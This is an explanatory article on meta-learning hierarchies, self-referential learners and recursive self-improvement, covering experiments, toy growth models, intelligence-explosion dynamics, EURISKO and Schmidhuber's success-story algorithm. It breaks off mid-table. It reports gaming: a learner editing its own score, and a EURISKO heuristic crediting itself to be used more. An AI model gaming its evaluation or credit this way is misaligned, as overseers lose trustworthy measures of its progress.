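# Self-referential learners and the returns to higher levels of learning to learn

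## Learning, learning to learn, and the levels above

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is machine learning in which one process improves the procedure by which another process learns. In ordinary machine learning, engineers choose the formula by which a neural network adjusts itself after an error, and training only sets the numbers inside the network. A meta-learning system works out at least part of the formula from experience with many tasks. A third process could then improve the meta-learning system, and a fourth could improve the third. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on such stacks of learners since his 1987 diploma thesis, and also on an alternative in which a single learner can rewrite its own learning procedure. Both ideas bear on recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which a system's improvements to itself also make it better at making further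 improvements. It is less settled how much each further level improves learning.

### One example, three levels

Take a neural network that must sort photographs of birds by species. The network is a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training program feeds it a batch of labelled photographs, measures the error, works out for each weight which direction would reduce that error (the gradient), and moves every weight a little that way:

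θ ← θ − αg

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and α for the learning rate, which sets the step size. This procedure is the base learner, at level 0. Only the weights change, and they store what it has learned. The feedback for each batch is the error on its photographs. The formula, the value of α and the initial weights all come from outside the learner.

A meta-learner, at level 1, is a second process that runs above the base learner and is given many tasks in turn, such as birds, mushrooms, street signs and handwritten letters. For each task, it lets the base learner train from scratch for, say, a thousand updates, measures how well the trained network does on fresh pictures, and then changes the learning rule. It may try another α, other starting weights, or perhaps another formula. It stores the rule, whose settings we can write as φ, and its feedback is one score per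 finished training run. That score measures how good the rule is at producing a competent network on whatever task comes next, rather than how much the system has learned about birds.

The meta-learner also follows a rule. Somebody chose how far to move φ after a poor score and how many tasks to try before moving it. A third process, the meta-meta-learner at level 2, can tune those settings, but it needs multiple families of tasks, such as pictures, speech and board games. For each family, it has to run the entire level-1 process and measure how quickly that process finds a good learning rule before adjusting the settings. The level (or order) of a procedure is the number of steps of "learning how to" between it and the task.

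*High-Order Deep Meta-Learning with Category-Theoretic Interpretation* (Mguni, 2025) describes much the same hierarchy for neural networks. The base network minimises its error on the task. The meta-learner minimises a meta-loss, computed on the base network after it has adapted. The level above has a meta-meta-loss, which aggregates the results of many meta-learned models. The network at this level tunes the meta-learner indirectly, by generating synthetic tasks for it to train on.

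### When a loop counts as a level

Training programs often contain many nested loops, but not every loop is a level of learning. Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, offers a usable test. A loop is a learning loop only if each pass acquires new, unpredictable information, stores it, and uses it before the pass ends. One loop is the "meta" of another only if what is learned in the first should improve learning in the second. Suppose a program has to find the best arm of a gambling machine. A programmer may write each pull as a loop over small reaching and grasping movements, but the information from a pull is useful only in later pulls, so the loop over movements adds no level.

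Miconi's own experiment has three loops that pass the test. A small recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself, so that a signal can persist after its source has gone) receives two binary signals in succession and must answer 0 or 1. Within a single trial, the network's activity stores the two signals. Over 400 trials of one task, its connections change after each trial according to reward, and these changes store the task itself, for example "answer 1 if the signals match". The outermost loop is an evolutionary algorithm, which sets the initial strength of every connection and how changeable each one is. It scores a candidate network by its errors over the last 100 of the 400 trials. After 1,000 generations the network could learn the matching task, although Miconi had excluded that task and its mirror image from evolution. Higher loops get feedback less often. With 500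 candidates per generation, it took 200 million trials in the lowest loop to produce 1,000 updates in the highest.

Miconi also removed a level by switching off the changeable connections. The network then learned neither the training tasks nor an easier held-out one, and doubling the number of neurons, which roughly doubled the computation, did not fix this. Extra memory alone does not explain the difference. When Miconi allowed changeable connections among only ten neurons, the network had about as much short-term storage as the doubled one (175 changing quantities against 150), and it still learned, though less smoothly. In this setting, adding a level helped more than using similar resources to increase size. But the tasks have three levels built into them, so it is not so surprising that a two-level system does badly. The innermost level also amounts to memorising two bits, which Miconi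 concedes is closer to learning to memorise than to learning to learn. It is much harder to say whether a third level helps on problems that do not demand one.

### The regress, and two answers to it

Each of these systems has a fixed top, which is the highest procedure in the system and one that nothing in the system can change. Miconi wrote the evolutionary algorithm by hand, and in the picture example somebody chose the rule by which level 2 makes its adjustments. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, point out that automating the search for learning algorithms leaves people with the job of designing the algorithm that searches. Another level can take over that job, but somebody has to write the new level's rule, and the same is true of every level added after it. This infinite regress still motivates new systems, including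 the self-editing language-model agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

The regress shows only that adding levels never removes the hand-designed part. This is not in itself an objection to stacking, because a fixed top level does harm only to the extent that a better one would have improved the learner, and a crude rule at level 3 might do nearly as well as a refined one.

One answer is therefore to end the stack at a sensible level. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. At the bottom, three operators each change one part of a language-model system: its training data, the code around the model, or the model's weights. An agent above them decides the order in which to apply the operators and rewrites the policy by which each one proposes changes. A second agent revises the first agent's scheduling policy. The stack ends there, with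 a sealed evaluator outside it. The boundary between levels is slightly blurred, because the model that the system is improving also fills every model-driven role. Better weights could presumably change the top agent too, although its place in the design is fixed.

The other answer is a self-referential learner, a learner whose own learning procedure is among the things it can read and change. Kirsch and Schmidhuber define the neural version by an update that can be written as

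φ ← g(φ, x)

where φ now covers every variable in the network, weights and running activity alike, x is the input, including any reward or error signal, and g is the computation that turns the present φ into the next one. The important feature is that φ stands on both sides. The numbers that change are also the numbers that determine how they change, so no separate meta-learner remains for anyone to freeze. A change to φ may alter the network's behaviour, or the way it alters its behaviour, or the way it alters that.

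### Does self-reference remove every fixed part?

Not in any of the designs discussed here, though the parts that stay fixed are not all of the same importance.

A self-referential learner needs an initial program, so somebody must write g, and somebody or something must supply the first φ. If a conventional optimiser sets those starting values, the system again has a fixed top level. Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that, in this case, a sufficiently large ordinary network with memory can represent every function that a self-referential network can. They avoid the optimiser by starting from random values, letting the network modify itself, and running the better-performing versions longer or more often.

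That adds a selection rule that the network cannot edit. The two authors leave open whether the rule counts as a minimal meta-optimiser. It seems to qualify under the definition of a fixed top, because it determines which self-modifications continue and nothing in the system can change it. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, however, it leaves the content of the modifications to the network.

Selection needs an evaluator to measure success. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, describes surrounding the self-modifying code with a framework that lets only useful changes survive. His Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, starts from axioms that describe what counts as useful. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues let agents edit the code that proposes edits, but keep the tasks, the evaluation, the choice of which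 agents to build on and the underlying language model fixed. They consider this a limit on full self-modification, but also an aid to stability and safety. Keeping the evaluator out of reach matters because a learner that can edit its own score may raise it without getting any better.

Hardware is the last candidate, and the hardest to avoid. However often a program rewrites itself, the same machine runs each version. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a related point about Metaⁿ, a system that generates layers of solvers by repeating one fixed operation. Adding layers can be useful, but one uniform procedure can still simulate the whole system. On this view, a more efficient trainer is still an effective procedure over the same resources, and proving that a change is an improvement does not prove that the agent can now decide problems that were beyond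 its class. That still leaves plenty of room for gains in speed, which are the gains at issue.

So a self-referential learner has some fixed part, but its method of proposing improvements need not be fixed.

### Claims that come apart

A network whose accuracy on birds has risen from 60 to 90 per cent has learned more about birds, but to find out whether it now learns faster, one has to train it on something new, such as mushrooms, and count the examples it needs. Miconi tried replacing evolution with one very long lifetime of 1,000 successive tasks, without resetting the connections in between. The resulting network could not pick up new tasks and stayed at chance on the held-out matching task, though it also did poorly on its training tasks, which makes the result harder to interpret. A network can also learn faster without any change to its learning rule. Schmidhuber notes that an ordinary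 network trained on one collection of images can learn another collection faster, because it carries over what it knows. He does not count this as true metalearning, so a speed-up on the next task is not enough to show that the learning rule has improved.

A system's improver is the part that proposes or makes changes to the system, and a system that performs better does not necessarily have a better improver. New self-editing coding agents are often derived from whichever agent scores highest on a programming benchmark, on the assumption that its descendants will be the most promising. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between benchmark score and potential for self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues give a clearer example, in which agents with equal scores had very unequal improvers. They took agents that had developed on two other kinds of work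 and tested them on grading olympiad mathematics, where they scored 0.0, no better than a fresh agent. They then froze the improver and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The fresh improver achieved a median gain of 0.0. The experienced improver, working on a fresh task-solving part, gained 0.620, while the experienced task-solving part with a fresh improver gained 0.100, with a very wide interval. Some of the gain came simply from correcting the answer format, because the fresh agent had scored zero by answering in the wrong format.

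The return to a level is the extra progress from adding one more level with total resources held equal. It differs from the return to a round, which is the extra progress from running the same improvement loop once more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loop gains 8, 4, 2 and 1 points over four rounds, and that with a further level tuning it, the gains are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 for the same total resources. The return to a round halves each time in both systems, but the added level still produces 7.5 more points in total, which someone who looked only at the diminishing gains would miss.

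In other cases, rounds of improvement are nearly worthless until the improver itself can change. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 rounds with a frozen improver on predicting whether conferences accept papers, and the median test score ended where it began, at 0.0. With an editable improver, it reached 0.710 after 100 rounds. The difference was smaller on designing reward functions for a simulated robot, where the score rose from 0.060 to 0.213 with the frozen improver and to 0.372 with the editable one. These comparisons match the number of rounds but not necessarily the computation, since an agent that rewrites itself may come to use more computation per round.

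### The question in exact form

That last difficulty grows with every level. *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) describes network layers whose weights are the output of a layer above, which may in turn get its own weights from another layer. A layer of order n has d′dkⁿ parameters, where d and d′ are the numbers of inputs and outputs and k is the size of the dimension that each order adds. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and k = 10, a plain layer has 10,000 parameters and a third-order layer has 10 million. If the third-order layer did better, the reason might be only that it has a thousand times as many parameters.

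A fair comparison therefore fixes a total budget B for preparing the system, covering the data and computation spent on every level. Let Tₙ(B) be the number of examples that the best system with levels 0 to n, built within that budget, then needs to reach a set score on a new task. The return to level n, as a speed-up, is

Rₙ = Tₙ₋₁(B) / Tₙ(B)

A value of 2 means that the level halved the number of examples needed, and a value of 1 means that it added nothing. A value below 1 means that the learner would have needed fewer examples if the same budget had gone to the lower levels. A self-referential learner has no numbered levels to add, so the nearest equivalent is to compare it with a copy that has the same budget but a frozen improver, and see whether its advantage keeps growing from round to round. For a stack, the question is whether level n+1 adds a speed-up comparable to that of level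 n when resources are held equal, or whether Rₙ falls towards 1 after the first level or two.

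## How gains compound across levels: a worked model

The tower, the loop and the break-even example below use simple arithmetic to show what would keep Rₙ high and what would lower it towards 1. Their numbers are invented, so they show which quantities matter but not how large those quantities are in real learners.

### A tower of rates

In this model, performance is a single score. A base learner on its own adds 1 point per step, so it gains 10 points in ten steps. If a meta-learner above it raises this rate by 1 after every step, the base learner adds 1 point in the first step, 2 in the second and 10 in the tenth, for a total of 55. If a third procedure, at level 2, also raises the meta-learner's rate by 1 after every step, the points per step become 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on up to 46, for a total of 175.

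In symbols, every step applies

xᵢ ← xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁

Here x₀ is the score, x₁ is the rate at which the base learner raises it, x₂ is the rate at which the meta-learner raises x₁, and so on up to a top rate that stays constant. *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (Lu, Towers and Foerster, 2023) simulates evolution under this rule, with random noise added to every number and only the fittest individuals surviving. With n rates above it, fitness grew roughly as tⁿ. Without noise or selection, and with every rate starting at 1, the totals can be calculated exactly.

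| Levels in the tower | Points gained in ten steps | Added by the last level | Ratio to the total one level lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base learner only) | 10 | 10 | |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 175 | 120 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 385 | 210 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 637 | 252 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 1,023 | | |

The absolute gain in the third column grows with each level up to the fifth, even though the fourth column shows diminishing returns. After the fifth level the absolute gain shrinks too, to 210, 120, 45, 10 and finally 1 point for the tenth. An eleventh level adds nothing, because a change at the top moves down one level per step and the ten steps end before it reaches the score.

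The final total, 1,023, is 2¹⁰ − 1. In an unlimited tower, every number starts at 1 and has an equal number above it, so all of them stay equal, and adding the number above is the same as doubling. A single number that adds itself to itself at every step also gains 1,023, going from 1 to 1,024. In this model, then, the simplest self-referential loop can replace infinitely many levels. Lu and colleagues built a version in which the top rate adds itself to itself, and fitness grew exponentially, though they caution that this exact form is probably unsuitable in most settings.

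The return to a level can be measured as a speed-up by comparing the time needed to reach a set score with and without that level. To gain 100 points, towers of one to five levels need 100, 14, 9, 8 and 7 steps. If steps stand in for examples and the levels use no resources of their own, R₁ is about 7, R₂ is 1.6, R₃ and R₄ are 1.1, and every later level has a return of exactly 1. Even under these favorable assumptions, nearly all the speed-up comes from the first level of learning to learn. Higher levels help more when the target is higher. To gain a million points, the same towers need 1,000,000, 1,414, 182, 71 and 43 steps, so the fifth level still makes the system 1.7 times as fast.

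### When higher levels are weaker

A meta-learner may improve its learner less strongly than the learner improves the score. Suppose instead that each rate starts at a tenth of the one below it: 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001. The totals after ten steps are now 10, 14.5, 15.7 and 15.91. The second level adds 45 per cent, the third about 8 per cent, and the fourth about 1 per cent. The unlimited tower reaches only 15.94, the same total as a single rate that starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent each step.

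So the answer turns on how fast the strength of the levels falls, but the number of steps matters too. Call the factor between neighbouring levels r and the number of steps T. The points that the next level adds, divided by the points that the nth level added, are

r(T − n) / (n + 1)

For r = 0.1 and T = 10, the second level contributes 0.45 times as much as the first, and the contributions keep shrinking from there. For T = 100, the second level contributes 4.95 times as much as the first. The totals after 100 steps are 100, 595, 2,212 and 6,133 points for one, two, three and four levels, and each added level contributes more than the one before it, up to the ninth. A weak level can therefore look useless in a short experiment and still matter a good deal in a long one. However, if the base learner solves its task within ten steps, the tower's potential gains by step 100 are irrelevant.

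### From a tower to a loop

For a self-referential learner, what matters is how strongly an improvement speeds up further improvement, and one exponent can express it:

dx/dt = xᵖ

Here x measures how good the system is, including at improving itself. When x doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2ᵖ, which is about 1.4 for p = 0.5, 2 for p = 1, and about 2.8 for p = 1.5.

Small differences in p lead to very different outcomes. Starting from x = 1, the loop reaches 36 at t = 10 with p = 0.5 and about 22,000 with p = 1. With p = 1.5, it goes to infinity at t = 2. This happens because p determines how the doubling time changes as x grows. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last, so relative growth keeps slowing. At p = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units of time and each later one takes about 0.71 times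 as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

The exponent also lets us compare the tower with the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) tabulates the growth that different feedback rules produce. An exponent of 0.5 leads to growth like t², and an exponent of 0.999 to growth like t¹⁰⁰⁰. A tower of n levels with a constant top grows like tⁿ in the long run, so it behaves like a loop with p = 1 − 1/n. Two levels correspond to p = 0.5, three to 0.67 and five to 0.8. Each extra level moves p a smaller distance towards 1, but no number of levels moves it past 1. Passing 1 would require a system twice as good to improve itself more than twice as fast, which never happens in a tower that only adds one number to another.

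Ord gives two reasons for caution about predicting future growth from a value of p measured on a benchmark. First, a power of x is only one possible form of feedback. If the speed of improvement is x log x, for instance, growth is faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Second, the exponent depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which they have improved exponentially. The same steady progress would therefore give p = 0 in Elo and p = 1 on the basic measure. Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends less on the choice of scale, since the answer is the same on any two scales that can only go to infinity together.

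A loop can also do worse than p = 0.5, where growth never stops. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If each point gained in one round of self-improvement leads to k points in the next, and k is below 1, then all the rounds together yield 1/(1 − k) times the first gain. With k = 0.5, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. Another of Yudkowsky's scenarios gives even smaller gains. If work w returns only log(w), then 1,000 units return 6.908, reinvesting that return raises it to 6.915, and further reinvestment leaves the third decimal unchanged. He presents these scenarios as rival positions to test. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback from automated AI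 research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

### What a level costs

So far the model has left out the steps that each extra level uses before it saves any. Suppose that a meta-learner needs 20,000 steps to find a better learning rule, and that the rule then saves 800 steps on every task. After 25 tasks, it has saved as many steps as it used. One level up, suppose that a meta-meta-learner takes 60,000 steps and cuts meta-learning in each new family of tasks from 20,000 steps to 5,000. It saves 15,000 steps per family, so it makes up for the 60,000 steps after four families.

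Whether one level is worthwhile can also depend on the others. If every family contains only ten tasks, the meta-learner alone saves 8,000 steps per family but uses 20,000, so it loses steps overall. With a meta-meta-learner, the meta-learner uses only 5,000 steps, for a net saving of 3,000 per family, and after 20 families the whole stack has saved as many steps as it has used. Testing each level separately and dropping the first one that uses more steps than it saves would miss this.

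*AutoLLMResearch* (2026), which trains a language-model agent on cheap experiments so that it can choose good settings for expensive ones, contains a general version of the first calculation. Meta-learning pays once the number of later tasks, K, satisfies

K > M·E / (ΔS·α)

M is the number of practice tasks and E the number of trials on each. ΔS is the number of trials saved on each later task, and α is the resources used by a later trial divided by those used by a practice trial. With M·E = 20,000, ΔS = 800 and α = 1, the threshold is again 25 later tasks. If a later trial uses ten times the resources of a practice trial (α = 10), the threshold drops to 2.5, so three tasks are enough. It therefore makes sense to practise on small models before configuring large ones, provided that the lessons carry over.

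*AutoLLMResearch* estimates that its agent uses 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours over 30 tasks than methods that start afresh each time. This figure is partly an extrapolation, because the experiments had fewer than 30 test tasks and the calculation scales up the average GPU-hours per task. The paper states that it does not claim a precise saving for any particular deployment.

Some levels also add computation every time they are used. The learned optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) took only 0.87 GPU-hours to train. But when it handles all the weights of a small GPT language model, each training step takes 2.336 times as long as with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser. To save any time, it would have to reach the same result in fewer than 43 per cent of the steps. It needs only 1.166 times as many arithmetic operations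 as Adam, so a better implementation might recover some of the lost time. On BERT, another language model, a step takes only 1.135 times as long. In the tower, an overhead like this would slow down every step, including those the base learner could have managed by itself.

A level's own computation may be only a small part of the computation it requires. *metaTextGrad* (2025) describes a language-model program, an optimiser that improves the program, and a meta-optimiser that improves the optimiser. In one pass of meta-optimisation on a set of algebra questions, the program used about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the optimiser about 100,000 and the meta-optimiser about 2,500. The meta-optimiser used about half a per cent of the total, but its feedback comes from running the levels below, so a fair count of the tokens needed for the pass is closer to the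 whole 502,500.

### What the tower takes for granted

The tower assumes that every level has room to improve, receives feedback it can use, and updates as often as the level below it. Each assumption can fail while the other two hold.

First, the gains depend on how much room the base learner has to improve. Suppose it can never gain more than 3 points per step, perhaps because the data contain no more. With a meta-learner, the rate goes 1, 2, 3 and stays there, so ten steps yield 27 points instead of 55. Adding a third level still yields 27, since the rate reaches its limit in the third step either way. A limit at a low level can thus make the levels above it redundant. Something similar may happen with stacked optimisers, each of which tunes the step size of the one below. *Gradient Descent* (2019) reports that each added level made the stack about ten times less sensitive to the step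 size that a person had chosen at the top, until the curves converged after five or six levels. That gain was in robustness rather than speed, but it also reached a limit.

A level with plenty of headroom also needs usable feedback about which changes help. If a meta-learner raises and lowers the rate equally often, the average rate stays at 1 and the average total after ten steps is 10, the same as without a meta-learner, even though running it takes resources. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans and Witkowski, 2021) illustrates the need for feedback using simulated organisms with two genes. One gene was the organism's fitness, and the other set how much its offspring's fitness would vary. The second gene did not affect the organism's own survival. When many lineages survived each generation, the second gene's value rose steadily and fitness followed a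 quadratic curve, as in a two-level tower. When only the fittest organism survived, fitness was higher at first, but the second gene showed no clear trend and the population eventually fell behind. Lu and colleagues prove a version of this result for rates of any order. Selecting only on present performance can therefore deprive a meta-level of feedback, and feedback may weaken at higher levels anyway.

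The least realistic assumption is that all levels update equally often. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines the levels of a learning system by how often they update, with higher levels updating less often, as they did in Miconi's experiment. If the meta-learner changes the rate only once every ten steps, it adds nothing over the first ten. Over 100 steps, the two-level tower gains 550 points instead of 5,050, and a third level that updates once every 100 steps has made no difference yet.

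Update speed also decides whether a loop with p above 1 can run away. The equation dx/dt = xᵖ feeds every improvement back at once, whereas a real system has to finish one version before that version can work on the next. If the loop with p = 1.5 advances in whole steps of one time unit, it reaches only about 4.8 after two steps, when the continuous version has become infinite. Ord shows that no loop with a fixed time per round can reach infinity in finite time, however large the gains, because it completes only finitely many rounds and each adds a finite amount. The rounds would have to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the rounds without limit. Once they reach a minimum length, a loop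 that gains a fixed percentage per round grows exponentially until it reaches a limit on further improvement.

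## From the 1987 thesis to policies that modify themselves

Improvement can feed back into further improvement only if a system can make useful changes to the part of itself that makes improvements. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, worked on this problem from 1976 with EURISKO, the successor to his program AM. AM explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb in "if … then …" form that suggest what to try next. It found concepts such as prime numbers, but it could not find good new heuristics for the areas those concepts opened up, and Lenat came to think that this was why it ran out of discoveries. He planned to treat heuristics as another subject for a program to explore.

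### EURISKO

In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), Lenat asked whether this would require a separate body of "meta-heuristics". EURISKO does without one. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stores every concept as a record with named slots, including heuristics, which have slots for their conditions, actions and estimated worth. A heuristic that edits records can therefore edit other heuristics, so the same heuristic may work on the design of a warship in one step and on another heuristic in the next.

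The warships come from a tournament of the game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave EURISKO a respectable starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the design, simulated battles between the variants, and looked for differences between winners and losers. Its alterations were random at first, but EURISKO turned the differences it found into design rules that restricted later alterations, so its way of searching changed with experience.

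The resulting fleet of 96 ships won the national tournament in 1981. It depended heavily on loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first such hit left 100, which was still enough. When the organisers changed the rules for 1982, many of the specific design rules became useless, but the more general heuristics still applied. One was that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. Using this heuristic, EURISKO quickly designed an almost defenceless ship that filled a key role in the new fleet, which also won.

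One would expect this kind of gain from learning to learn, but a tournament doesn't compare the program with a copy that lacks the heuristic. Lenat's own contribution is also hard to separate from the program's. Over 1,300 hours of computing, he reviewed the results about every twelve hours, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

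EURISKO had more modest results elsewhere. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report three experiments on three-dimensional circuits that produced some novel designs and design rules. In mathematics, the program considered about 1,000 new concepts over 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, and seven were useful new kinds of slot. By Lenat's estimate, EURISKO spent about a quarter of its running time in mathematics trying to produce heuristics and slots, which made up 9 per cent of the interesting concepts. That time could still have been worthwhile if the new heuristics had made later work much faster. One was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once, and Lenat thought EURISKO would have run better with this heuristic from the beginning. But the program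 found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

### Why EURISKO stalled

Part of the trouble was how much work feedback took. Lenat noted that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because it can mean creating and testing a dozen concepts. If every level needs a dozen trials of the level below, judging one heuristic takes 12 tests, judging a heuristic that writes heuristics takes 144, and judging one at the next level up takes 1,728. Lenat had decided not to have a separate category for rules that work on rules, but EURISKO eventually created one and kept it after recording how much longer those rules took to run on other rules.

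The quality of the changes was a bigger problem. Lenat stored EURISKO's control loop, which chooses topics, tasks and heuristics, in the same kind of record as everything else so that the program could improve it. Every attempt produced bugs. He blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. A system with full access to its own improver may still gain nothing if it has no good way to propose changes.

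In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown write that learning heuristics was much harder than they had first expected, and they connect the difficulty with representation. AM stored its mathematical concepts as short programs in LISP, a language whose basic operations are close to those of mathematics, so a small edit to such a program often gave another sensible concept. For instance, relaxing a test for whether two lists are equal may give a test for whether they have the same length. The same edits to a heuristic's code almost always gave something useless. Lenat therefore designed a new language in which each slot holds one meaningful part of a heuristic, and small edits began to work more often. EURISKO could add new kinds of slot, but the language that made its higher-level edits worthwhile was largely Lenat's work.

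Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO at MIT, had a different explanation. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argues that discovery stops when a program cannot build further concepts from its new ones. A program that can only combine pairs of its 20 original concepts has at most 400 ordered pairs to try, and soon exhausts them. If it can also combine the results, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

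His example comes from AM rather than EURISKO. A heuristic called CANONIZE took the two tests just mentioned, "equal" and "same length", and built an operation that replaces every element of a list with the same token. This makes any two lists of the same length identical, and Lenat named the resulting lists "Numbers". The step took AM from set theory into number theory, but CANONIZE could not do anything with lists of identical tokens, so AM never used it again. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, k falls to zero after one impressive step.

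EURISKO also had trouble assigning credit. It used the worth of a heuristic to decide how much to rely on it. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, in an Alignment Forum article, describe a heuristic that entered its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would have made the program use it more often. They add that someone had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics by hand for every new domain. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, objected that systems like EURISKO either left many essential parts unmodifiable or had no convincing way to assign credit across the whole system, or both. His own early work also lacked a convincing way to assign credit.

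### The 1987 thesis

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich was *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), which lists EURISKO among its keywords. In it he argued that no small set of algorithms can capture learning, because good learning strategies depend on context and on what the learner already knows. He concluded that a system should treat every problem as at least two, solving it and improving its strategies for solving it. It should also try to improve the way it improves those strategies, and so on.

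One of his designs, meta-evolution, extends genetic programming, which starts with a population of computer programs, scores each one on a task, and makes new programs from the better ones. The variation operators that make the new programs are usually fixed. Mutation changes a random piece of a program, and crossover swaps pieces between two programs. These operators are crude because they ignore what the pieces do.

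Schmidhuber treated an operator as a program that takes one or two programs as input and outputs a new one, so evolution can improve operators too. He placed a population of modifying programs above the population of task programs. A modifying program is rewarded when the programs it modifies do well. A third population can modify the second in the same way, and the hierarchy can grow without limit. If the task programs are arithmetic formulas, for example, a modifying program might learn to change constants often and leave whole sub-formulas intact, while a program one level higher might learn which kinds of edit tend to produce good modifying programs.

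Meta-evolution still stacks one level on another, and Schmidhuber soon found the separate levels unnatural. He also designed PSALMs (prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms) to collapse all the levels into one. These systems start with strategies that they can inspect and manipulate, and they apply those strategies to themselves. Reward then has to push the system towards an organisation that suits its environment.

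Schmidhuber's experiments were much smaller than his proposal. In 1986 he and two collaborators had used a genetic algorithm, with ordinary mutation and crossover, to evolve Prolog programs for simple tasks. For the thesis he implemented a simple language that could refer to itself and extend itself, and reported a few results from putting it under pressure to organise itself. According to the abstract, these results show no concrete case of self-reference, and the computers available were clearly too weak to make meaningful self-reference likely in a reasonable time. Meta-evolution was an algorithmic scheme, and learning at many levels remained a proposal. Schmidhuber has since described the thesis as the first concrete design for recursively self-improving AI. Whether or not it was the first, "design" is accurate, because the thesis contains no measurement of what a higher level adds.

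Bruce Edmonds later tested co-evolved operators in *Meta-Genetic Programming* (1998). He wrote the variation operators as program trees of any length and evolved them alongside the programs they altered. His test problem was parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The same framework allows further populations of operators, or a population that acts on itself. Edmonds found that the method needs an operator language that preserves variety in the population being altered. An operator that merely copied the best program would score well for a while but leave no variation for selection to act on. A similar problem arose in Frans and Witkowski's simulations when only the fittest organism survived.

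Schmidhuber's next step, in 1992 and 1993, was a neural network that could change its own weights. He trained it by gradient descent, but found this unsatisfactory because it could get stuck in local minima and needed training sequences that could be repeated exactly. In 1994 he proposed a method that needs neither gradients nor exact repetition.

### A table that can change itself

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In Schmidhuber's 1994 system, the policy is a table of probabilities. The system has a row of program cells, and for each cell the table gives the probability of every possible instruction or argument. To act, the system moves along the row, picks each cell's contents at random according to these probabilities, and executes the result. In one experiment, each cell had 19 possible contents, each with a starting probability of 1/19, so the system's early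 behaviour was close to random.

Most instructions add, copy, jump or act on the environment. Two others change the table: IncP raises an entry and DecP lowers one. Suppose an instruction has its starting probability of 0.053 in some cell, and the system executes IncP on it with a setting of 50. This halves the probability that the cell will hold any other instruction and raises the instruction's own probability to 0.526.

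IncP is also one of the instructions that a cell can contain. So the system can make IncP more likely in a particular cell, which changes where and how often it will modify itself later. It can do the same to whatever produced that change. The table has no separate region for learning or for learning to learn. Schmidhuber calls such a table a self-modifying policy.

Another special instruction, EndSelfMod, ends a batch of changes and allows them to be evaluated. The system needs some control over when evaluation begins because two changes may be harmful separately but useful together, and reward may take a long time to arrive. Every probability has a lower limit, so EndSelfMod will eventually run and the system cannot postpone evaluation indefinitely. The limit also maintains some exploration.

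### The success-story test

Almost all the changes that such a system makes at the start are useless or harmful, so it needs a way of getting rid of them. Before each change, the system saves the old probabilities on a stack, together with the time and the total reward so far. A fixed procedure then checks whether the surviving changes have been followed by faster and faster reward. Schmidhuber later named this the success-story algorithm. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times at which the surviving batches of changes began, from oldest to newest. Schmidhuber, in *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, gives the condition as

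R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < …

The leftmost term is the average reward per step over the system's entire life. Each later term is the average since one of the surviving batches began. If the newest batch does not have a higher average than the one before it, the procedure restores the probabilities saved when that batch began and checks again.

For example, a system might change itself at t = 400, when its total reward is 80, and again at t = 700, when the total is 170. The table shows its average reward per step at two later times.

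| Measured from | At t = 1,000 (reward 300) | At t = 1,400 (reward 345) |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 0.30 | 0.246 |
| t = 400 | 0.37 | 0.265 |
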